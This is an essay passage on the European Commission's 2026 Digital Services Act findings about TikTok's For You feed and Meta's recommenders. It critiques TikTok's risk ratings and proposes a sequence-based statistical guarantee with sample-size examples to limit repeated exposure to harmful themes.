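By late 2026, the European Commission had turned to the design of recommenders themselves. In February, it preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the Digital Services Act for addictive design. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists the platform's "highly personalised recommender system" among the features at issue. In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook, again citing personalised recommendation algorithms (MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026).

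The case closest to the subject of these guarantees came on 6 November, when the European Commission issued preliminary findings about "rabbit holes" in TikTok's For You feed. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission objects that the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even videos about sadness, isolation or body image. It considers this repeated exposure harmful to mental health, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

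Isola's analysis shows that TikTok's 2025 risk assessment lacked many parts of a checkable claim. TikTok rated "online engagement risks" as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. This category combines repeated exposure with long hours of use and social comparison, so readers can't tell from the ratings how likely TikTok thought repeated exposure was to harm minors or adults.

TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes its rules permit but that may become harmful through repetition. TikTok did not state a limit on that repetition, so it did not offer the kind of guarantee for this safeguard that conformal methods provide. It supported its medium rating partly with data on videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Isola objects that removals are not evidence about this safeguard, which deals with videos that stay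 on the platform.

The Commission's preliminary view is that the safeguards don't do enough to reduce how often users see similar content. It also found that viewing time counts for more than users' explicit choices to see less of something, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. It wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control, the Los Angeles Times reported in *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026). If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

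De Toni and colleagues' filter would meet part of this demand, because it gives users' flags a measurable effect. But they still ranked videos by predicted watch time in their tests, and they warn that relying on repeated videos could keep exposing people to the same content. A platform that adopted their design unchanged could reduce the share of flagged videos while making the feed more repetitive.

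To limit rabbit holes, a platform would need a loss that measures sequences of videos. For example, the platform could count a user's month as a failure if any 50 consecutive videos include more than five about body image. If a random sample of 299 users had no failures, the failure rate among all users would be at most 1%, with 95% confidence. If there were three failures, the same guarantee would require a sample of about 775 users. These are small samples for a large platform, and reviewers could label the videos by theme without waiting for users to flag them.

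Because each video a user watches affects what comes next, the platform would have to run this test on the live feed. It would also have to repeat the test after major updates and support the choice of five videos in 50 with health evidence. On a service with 45 million users, a failure rate of 1% would still mean failures for 450,000 people a month. But a regulator could check that figure and decide whether to accept it, which is not possible with a rating of "medium".
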